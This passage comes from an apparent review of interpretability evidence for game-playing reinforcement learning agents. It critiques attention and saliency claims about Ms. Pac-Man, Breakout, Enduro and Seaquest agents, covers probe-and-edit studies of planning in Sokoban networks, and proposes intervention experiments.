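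The saliency comparison described earlier supports the claim that the agent reads ahead. Blurring points along the paths in front of Ms. Pac-Man changed the value estimate, so the agent was using information from those points. But the blur altered only what was already on the screen, so the result isn't evidence that the agent predicted where the ghosts would go. It also isn't evidence that the agent compared the paths, because a value estimate can combine the prospects on all nearby paths without ranking them.

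The agent may have been attending to pellets rather than checking for ghosts. Pellets line the corridors, and each one earns a reward. A query that matches pellets near the player would produce a bright strip along the corridor, and blurring those pellets could lower the predicted reward. To test this, an experimenter could remove the pellets from one corridor and see whether the attention still sweeps along it. The what/where colours would also help test this, but the paper's example of them comes from Enduro.

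Game scores don't establish whether scanning is useful. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent scored about twice as much with memory-driven queries as without them, as one would expect if sweeping the corridors is useful, but these queries could also help in other ways. In Alien, the attention agent scored lower than the feedforward baseline (206.9% against 271.8%), so any benefit from scanning there wasn't enough to put it ahead.

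A more direct test would use a fork in the maze where Ms. Pac-Man turned left. The experimenter would restore the game to just before the turn, add pellets at the far end of the right-hand corridor and let the agent choose again. If Ms. Pac-Man now turned right, information about that corridor must have influenced the choice. Even then, the agent might only have learned to go where there are more pellets. To show that it compares routes, the experimenter would have to find representations of both routes in its internal activity and change one of them. Mott and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

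### What a trip wire would have to do

The trip-wire claim is that an object crossing the attended spot causes the agent to act. In Breakout, Mott and colleagues describe attention first spreading around the general area of the ball, then narrowing to a small part of its path. Once the ball crosses that point, the paddle moves towards it. In Space Invaders, two attended spots move with the player's cannon, one on each side. When a bullet crosses one of them, the cannon moves the other way.

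The order of events is weak evidence because a falling ball has to cross a spot above the paddle shortly before every return, whatever made the paddle move. Attention could also have narrowed because the agent had already detected the ball. If the query causes the narrowing, the policy LSTM must have held some relevant information before the ball reached the spot.

Changing the ball's speed could test whether the paddle moves because the ball has crossed the spot. Suppose the spot is 60 pixels above the paddle. If crossing it triggers the move, the paddle should start when the ball is 60 pixels away, whether the ball falls at 2 or 4 pixels per frame. An agent that instead starts moving 20 frames before the ball lands would react at 40 pixels at the slower speed and 80 at the faster one. The experimenter would need to record the spot's position in each trial, since the agent might place it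 higher for a faster ball.

A stronger test is to move the spot without moving the ball. If the experimenter shifts the attention weights up by three cells, or 24 pixels, a ball falling at 3 pixels per frame reaches the new spot eight frames sooner. The paddle should then start moving two decisions earlier. The answer vector also contains the spot's position, which could affect the paddle too. To avoid this, the experimenter could take the content numbers from the shifted map and the position numbers from the original.

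The splicing method that the researchers used for the fish in Seaquest would also suit Space Invaders. An experimenter could paste a bullet into the left-hand spot for a single decision and see whether the cannon moves right. A bullet just as close to the cannon but outside the spot should have less effect. The experimenter could also erase a real bullet from the agent's frames only while it is inside the spot. If the cannon still dodges on time, crossing the spot isn't what triggers the move.

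The paper reports none of these tests and doesn't measure the delay between a crossing and an action, so "trip-wire" remains a description of how the videos look. The word also suggests a sharper boundary than the network has. A cell's patch is 36 pixels wide after one step, so a ball can start to affect the cell about 18 pixels from the centre.

Likewise, the attention spot on the road in Enduro shows only that the agent reads information from a place other cars may enter. Calling it a trip wire would require evidence that a car entering the spot makes the player steer or brake.

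### The far end of the warp tunnel

Yang and colleagues show three frames in which Ms. Pac-Man travels through a warp tunnel. One of the agent's gazes is on her, and the other is on the exit at the opposite side of the maze. They argue that the agent is aware of where she will come out, and conclude that it "has planning in its 'mind'".

RS-Rainbow's design makes it hard to infer from a gaze whether the agent connects the tunnel's entrance with its exit. The agent scores each region separately, so Ms. Pac-Man's arrival at the entrance can't raise the exit's score. If the agent does connect the two, it must do so in the later layers, which the gaze doesn't show.

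Something near the exit may have attracted the gaze. The researchers say the agent uses the tunnels to collect rewards on the other side. In another of their examples, the gaze lands on a cherry near a tunnel entrance at the lower left, and Ms. Pac-Man then takes a tunnel on the right to reach it. The cherry could explain both the gaze and the route. Removing the pellets and fruit around an exit would show whether the gaze still goes there.

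Frostbite raises a similar problem. Yang and colleagues find that one gaze is usually on a white ice block, which they describe as the next jumping destination. White blocks are the ones the player still has to collect, so a simple detector of white blocks would also often highlight the next destination. Frames with several white blocks in reach would be more useful, because one could check how often the gaze is already on the block the player jumps to next.

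### The ball's path in DARQN

The caption for soft DARQN's Breakout sequence refers to the ball's trajectory without distinguishing where the ball has been from where it is going. A region's patch is wide enough to include part of both.

DARQN is also poorly suited to attending to an empty place where the ball will arrive because, as with identical enemies, it can favour one empty region over another only if their surroundings differ.

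Sorokin and colleagues say the sequence for hard DARQN shows the agent's "immediate response" when the ball briefly disappears. If attention kept moving along the expected path while the ball was invisible, this would be good evidence of prediction, since the image alone couldn't guide attention there. The caption doesn't state that this happened. An experimenter could test for it by hiding the ball for several frames at different points in its flight and comparing the centre of the attention map with the ball's true position.

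### Moving the gap in the Breakout wall

Skilled Breakout agents often open a gap through one side of the wall and send the ball up through it, where it bounces along the top rows and destroys many bricks. This has become a famous example of apparent strategy in a game-playing network. Saliency maps seem to confirm it, because the gap, or tunnel, lights up. Atrey and colleagues put the claim into the form they recommend:

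bricks are salient ⟹ the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, resulting in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it

They reasoned that an agent with a general concept of a tunnel should respond to one anywhere in the wall. Using Toybox, they took a frame with a salient tunnel and altered it in several ways:

1. They shifted the bricks sideways. The saliency on the tunnel became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right.
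2. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained this difference. They therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the pattern still wasn't symmetrical.
3. They mirrored the bricks, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. The original saliency pattern didn't carry over to the mirrored tunnel in either case.

Breakout works the same way when mirrored, so mirroring should make no difference to an agent that has learned to aim at tunnels in general. The researchers conclude that the saliency depended on the tunnel's location. This counts against the idea that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, though it may still have learned to aim at a tunnel where it usually makes one.

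The case study measures saliency, not where the ball goes, so the agent might still hit the ball through a mirrored tunnel. It also uses a feedforward agent without attention. After its convolutional layers, that network has separate connections for each screen position, so what it learns about a tunnel on one side needn't carry over to the other. The DeepMind agent applies the same content query everywhere, which might help it recognise a tunnel in a new place. The same alterations would test this, as well as the claims about corridors and trip wires.

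### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Research on Sokoban offers stronger evidence of planning. In this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls and open squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

The agents in these studies use DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The main version runs a stack of three ConvLSTM layers three times before every move. It has no attention layer and no built-in model of the game's rules. Like the DeepMind Atari agent, it keeps a separate memory for each cell of a grid.

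#### Decoding a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers used to predict a given fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square.

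Each probe had only 160 parameters and read the 32 memory values for a single square. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board itself, so the agent's memory contained information about future moves that a simple classifier couldn't get from the board. In a further test, the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The decoded plans became more accurate over those steps, as one would expect if the agent was still working them out.

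To find out whether the agent uses these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short one. They edited its memory by adding a probe's learned vector w to the memory g of a square:

g′ = g + w

Each edit added the vector for "never" on the short route. At the start of the long route, it added the vector for the direction that leads along that route. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Random vectors of similar size served as a control.

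| Edited layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied greatly from one set to the next, but the probe vectors did much better on average in every layer. This shows much more than a picture of where an agent attends, because Bush and colleagues identified a planned route before the agent took it, changed it and got the behaviour they expected. The edits don't show how the agent chooses between routes, though, because they suppress one and promote the other. As evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, the researchers rely mainly on examples in which the decoded plan runs into a problem and then changes.

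Their experiment closest to the scanning claim used a DRC agent trained on Mini PacMan, a simplified maze game with food, pills and ghosts. The probes that worked in Sokoban found little, but other probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and the agent seemed to consider several paths at once. They call these results very preliminary.

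#### Information that the agent hardly uses

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on harder levels. It distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best.

A probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. Editing the memory with this probe produced the intended change in 49.3% of cases. Counting a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the rate to 82.5%, since the agent often resisted pushes that would ruin the level.

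The probe for the player's own movements predicted them fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3%, but using it to edit the memory had the intended effect in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with the more lenient count. A network can therefore contain information about the future that is easy to decode but has little influence in that form. A bright path on an attention map could likewise reflect information that has little influence.

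The team found no representation of how good each plan was and no mechanism for choosing between simultaneous plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search.

#### Two routes in competition

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, found such a mechanism, in which individual channels of the network's memory directly represent future moves. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent plans to push a box to the right. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

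Erasing what all 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The most relevant test of how the network compares routes is a level with two equally good routes for one box, either down and then right or right and then down. At first, both routes were active in the network. Within two steps, the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other, because channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They found similar connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

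The agent compares the routes by something other than their length. In another level, the researchers started the network with two partly built plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. When both plans were two squares short of the target, the agent chose the longer route. When the plan for the longer route had three squares left and the plan for the shorter route had two, it chose the shorter route. The agent seems to prefer the plan that connects first or most strongly, which usually favours short routes because they take less time to build.

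The network can also abandon a path that hits a wall. Negative activity at the wall spreads back along the path and weakens it, so another path can replace it. In one level, the researchers forced this activity to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across transitions from 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold imminent moves.

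None of this shows that the Atari agents plan. The 2025 study covers one design and one game, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. The Sokoban board also changes only when the agent moves, whereas the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man keep moving. But the method could transfer to the DeepMind agent. An experimenter could train probes on its ConvLSTM and policy LSTM to predict which corridors Ms. Pac-Man will enter, check whether the rejected corridors are also represented, and then edit the representation of one of them.

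AI systems may be able to do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked them whether it forms internal plans, without telling them the published answer. Over three runs, the group recovered an average of 75.8% of 11 findings from a study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-authored. That study had been public since April 2025, so the underlying models may have been trained on it. The group was better at finding information with probes than at editing that information to change the player's behaviour, and it missed that the player plans from both ends.

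## Reported behaviour: reading the score and other status displays

Some of the published maps highlight parts of the screen that mainly show how the game is going, such as a score, a gauge or a counter:

| Agent | Display | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind agent | Score | In most games, heads cover the score as well as the player and enemies |
| Soft DARQN | Oxygen gauge in Seaquest | Most attention is on the gauge, then moves to the submarine as it surfaces |
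| RS-Rainbow | Mileage board in Enduro | One gaze leaves the cars for the board when 13 cars remain |
| RS-Rainbow | Flags in Enduro | Both gazes rest on the flags that mark the day's target as met, while the agent does nothing |
| RS-Rainbow | Dawn sky in Enduro | One gaze moves to the sky and mountains, and the agent starts driving before the new race |
| RS-Rainbow | Igloo in Frostbite | One gaze moves to the igloo when it is almost finished |

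The evidence again consists of selected frames and videos.

### Why a display helps to predict reward

The agents receive no reward for reading a display, but a region can gain attention weight just by helping to predict reward. A display may show the stage of the game, the time remaining or when rewards will stop.

In Enduro, the agent earns a point for each car it passes until it meets the day's target, and then nothing until the next day. Suppose it passes one car every ten decisions. With N cars to go, and leaving out the next day's rewards, the expected return is

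V = γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … + γ¹⁰ᴺ

With γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Cars left | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.46 |
| 50 | 9.40 |
| 13 | 6.90 |
| 3 | 2.46 |
| 0 | 0 |

The road can look the same in every row. Early in the day, the counter hardly affects the prediction, because discounting reduces the last few rewards to almost nothing. Near the end, an agent that ignored the counter would predict far too much reward. This could explain why RS-Rainbow's attention moves to the board so late, although the overtaking rate in the example is made up.

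It could also explain why Yang and colleagues noticed no change in the agent's driving at that point. If the counter lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the best action stays the same. RS-Rainbow's last layers estimate the value of the situation, V, separately from the advantage of each action, A, a design that comes from Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

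Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − the average of A over all actions

Wang and colleagues made gradient saliency maps of V and A in Enduro. When no cars were in front, V was sensitive to the road, the horizon and the score, while A was sensitive to very little. When a car was immediately ahead, A became sensitive to the screen too. Their "score" is probably the same panel, since each point in Enduro is one car passed. Their agent had no attention layer, so an agent can learn to use this display without one.

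### The oxygen gauge

Some displays show information the player needs, such as the oxygen gauge in Seaquest. An agent with a long memory could instead count the steps since it last surfaced, but DARQN trained on only four steps at a time.

Soft DARQN's sequence fits this account, because the attention is mostly on the gauge before the submarine surfaces. The hard version, which never learned to surface, would make a useful comparison, but the Seaquest sequence that Sorokin and colleagues published for it shows it attacking an enemy.

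An agent can detect the gauge and still respond badly. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, found that DQN's value estimates in Seaquest were highly correlated with the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. But the estimates didn't rise when the submarine was about to refuel. If it had no diver on board, it climbed almost to the surface as its oxygen fell and carried on shooting there. (Surfacing without a diver costs a life.)

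Zahavy and colleagues also noticed that the gauge flickers when oxygen is low. An agent might respond to the flicker rather than the length of the bar. Pasting a short, steady bar into the agent's frames would help show which one it responds to.

*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar swap on a different agent, Mask-Attention A3C, which has a ConvLSTM but no query. It produces two sigmoid attention maps, one for the policy and one for the value estimate.

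The researchers pasted a full gauge into the image shortly before the submarine refilled its oxygen, without changing the real oxygen level. In the next published frame, the policy map no longer highlighted the gauge. The submarine rose for two frames and then went down. By then, the value map covered the whole gauge, as it normally does when oxygen is plentiful.

This altered sequence is better evidence than an unaltered one, because the policy map changed as soon as the display did. The evidence about behaviour is weaker. Itaya and colleagues describe only one sequence, and they write that the submarine "rose to sea level" before it descended. If it reached the surface, it would have refilled its oxygen and probably gone down again anyway. A second run from the same moment, with the gauge unaltered, would show whether the swap affected its behaviour.

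Learning to refuel seems difficult, judging by the agents' game scores. The agent with both maps averaged 6,702 points in Seaquest, while the versions with one map or none averaged between 2,728 and 2,786. Only the agent with both maps learned to replenish its oxygen, which the researchers attribute to its emphasis on the gauge. But these are the best of five training runs for each design, so luck may have played a part. The researchers also inverted the policy map, swapping high and low weights. This cut the average to 281, but it altered every region, so it doesn't show how much the gauge alone mattered.

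### What the score adds

The score usually records progress without affecting what happens next. It can still help an agent predict reward if it gives information that the rest of the screen doesn't.

An accurate value estimate in Breakout has to take account of the score, because the second of the game's two walls of bricks looks like the first. When a wall is almost gone, a score of about 400 means that a whole new wall is coming, while a score of about 800 means that the rewards are nearly over.

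The same dependence could make the agent play worse. Zahavy and colleagues noted that the best agents of the time stalled at around 450 points, roughly the value of one wall. They suspected that the agents depended too much on the score's pixels to cope with the second wall. They based this on gradient maps that highlighted the digits, and they proposed training an agent without those pixels.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, later trained PPO agents with and without the display. They were studying reward models, which are networks that learn to predict the reward at each step. Some of their agents trained on the game's true reward and others on a model's predictions:

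| Game | Reward used in training | Return, score shown | Return, score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | True | 360.3 | 258.5 |
| Breakout | Predicted | 141.9 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | True | 1,746 | 934 |
| Seaquest | Predicted | 712 | 540 |

With the true reward, removing the score lowered the return by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. These drops are consistent with the display helping agents learn, but the table does not show how much results varied between training runs, and Seaquest results vary widely.

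In Seaquest, the score digits change at the same step as the reward arrives, so the reward model could detect a reward from that change alone. Its predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the score display. In Breakout, the digits change one step too late to help. The reward model for that game was most sensitive to the ball, and its predictions stayed accurate without the score.

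This shortcut is less useful for estimating value, because a value estimate predicts future rewards. The DeepMind agent doesn't need the shortcut at all, because it receives the previous reward as an input.

Agents can learn without seeing the score. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) removes the score from the input images in most games, but the agent still receives its rewards from the emulator. Even when the score is visible, an agent may not depend on it. In the Breakout experiments by Beylier and colleagues described earlier, changing the score display had no measurable effect on play.

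### The score and the value estimate in Ms. Pac-Man

Mott and colleagues write that their agent attends to the score and that the score is important for estimating value. Their saliency comparison in Ms. Pac-Man, described earlier, supports this only for the feedforward baseline. The attention agent's value estimate was most sensitive to the paths ahead rather than the score.

The example therefore doesn't support the claim for the attention agent, and it suggests that the score was not the main influence on that agent's value estimate in Ms. Pac-Man. It doesn't refute the claim for other games. It may also understate the score's influence here, because the agent could have kept the approximate score in memory from the unblurred frames.

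A better test would change the digits for a long stretch of play. If the agent uses the score to judge the stage of the game, showing a late-game score in a maze full of pellets should alter its value estimate. The experimenter could then set the attention weights on the display to zero in all four heads. If the altered digits then had no effect, their influence must have come through those weights.

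### Altering the score in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues did change the digits, in Amidar, using the same kind of agent as in their enemy experiment, with no attention layer. They noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same scores. An agent could in principle learn which move to make at each score, as if it were following a table. They stated the idea as a hypothesis:

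score is salient ⟹ the agent has learned to use the score as a guide to the board, resulting in similar paths from game to game

The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways and recorded reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. They measured saliency in a box around the score. The last three columns show how closely the change in reward tracked the change in saliency, with both measured against the original game:

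| Displayed score | Correlation, object saliency | Correlation, perturbation saliency | Correlation, gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Becomes a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Stays at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

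All four alterations changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The resets and random numbers, which made the score jump around, most clearly reduced the reward. However, saliency over time was nearly the same as in the original game, so the saliency maps alone could not have shown which alterations would hurt the agent.

The correlations are weak, and the largest, 0.286, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper's main text states that all but one of the object-saliency correlations are statistically insignificant, but in its appendix only the fixed score's correlation is insignificant. The significance of the others is doubtful, because successive steps in a game are not independent. The researchers' handling of early deaths may also have created some correlation. After a death, they held the reward constant and set the saliency to zero, so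 both measures departed from the original game at the same moment.

The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it affected play, but they couldn't show how the agent used the number. Covering or blurring the digits can change the output just as much when the number is wrong as when it is right, so saliency can stay high even when play deteriorates sharply.

The results also count against the simplest version of the table idea, in which the agent looks up each move by its score. Such an agent should have failed when the score never changed, but the paper singles out the jumping scores as the harmful ones. The agent may have combined the score with other information about its position.

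Like a saliency value, an attention weight on the score doesn't show what the score contributes to the decision. The same four alterations would be worth trying on the DeepMind agent.

### The countdown, the flags and the dawn sky

When 13 cars remain, the agent's attention shifts, which Yang and colleagues compare to a runner celebrating before the finish. The comparison is misleading because fewer remaining cars means less reward available until the next day. If the agent reads the counter, its Q-values should fall as the count does.

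Something other than the counter may draw the gaze. RS-Rainbow can't count steps, because it retains only four frames. But if it passes cars at a steady rate, the last 13 will come at about the same time each day, when the light may also have changed. Different light could lower the scores of the regions with cars and leave the board with the highest score, even if the board's own score hasn't changed. A gaze is also large enough to include other pixels near the board.

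The interpretation of the flags leads to a stronger prediction because it includes an action. The agent stops driving after it meets the day's target, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it recognises the flags as a sign of zero return. This would explain low Q-values, but not why the agent does nothing, since all actions are equally good if none brings a reward. Some small difference between the Q-values must favour inaction, and its source can't be identified from the agent's gaze.

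Before the next race, the agent starts driving again while the flags are still up. One gaze is now on the background, and Yang and colleagues argue that the agent recognises dawn by the unique colours of the light grey sky and orange mountains, but RS-Rainbow receives greyscale frames, so it can't use colour. It could use brightness, but dawn may also change the brightness of the road and cars. The researchers note that a background object can become associated with reward because the game is deterministic.

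Swapping parts of the image would separate these explanations. The experimenter would have to alter all four frames in the stack and leave the game itself unchanged:

| Claim | Swap | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the countdown | Show 100 cars left when there are really 13, and 13 when there are really 100 | The gaze follows the displayed number, and the Q-values rise or fall with it |
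| The flags make the agent stop | Paste the flags over the counter in mid-race, and replace them with a counter after the target | The agent stops in mid-race, and drives after the target |
| The sky makes the agent start | Put a dawn sky and mountains into night frames, and a night background into dawn frames | The agent starts early with the dawn background, and late with the night one |

If the agent still started on time with a night background, it must have used the light on the rest of the screen. The gaze and the action also need to be measured separately, because the gaze could move to the pasted dawn sky without any effect on the driving. The sky would then explain where the agent looks but not its head start.

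### The half-built igloo

In Frostbite, the igloo shows the player's progress, and the player can enter it only when it is complete. Yang and colleagues report that one gaze frequently moves to the igloo as it nears completion, which they interpret as checking progress.

This is plausible, because the agent needs to know when to run for the entrance. But one patch may be large enough to contain both the igloo and the white ice blocks that the same gaze often covers. The gaze sometimes covers the player too, and the player could also be the reason for it.

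An experimenter could paint a finished igloo over a half-built one without moving the player or the ice blocks. If the agent uses the igloo to judge its progress, it should leave the ice too early and run for an entrance that doesn't yet exist in the game. Painting a half-built igloo over a finished one should keep the agent jumping on the ice.
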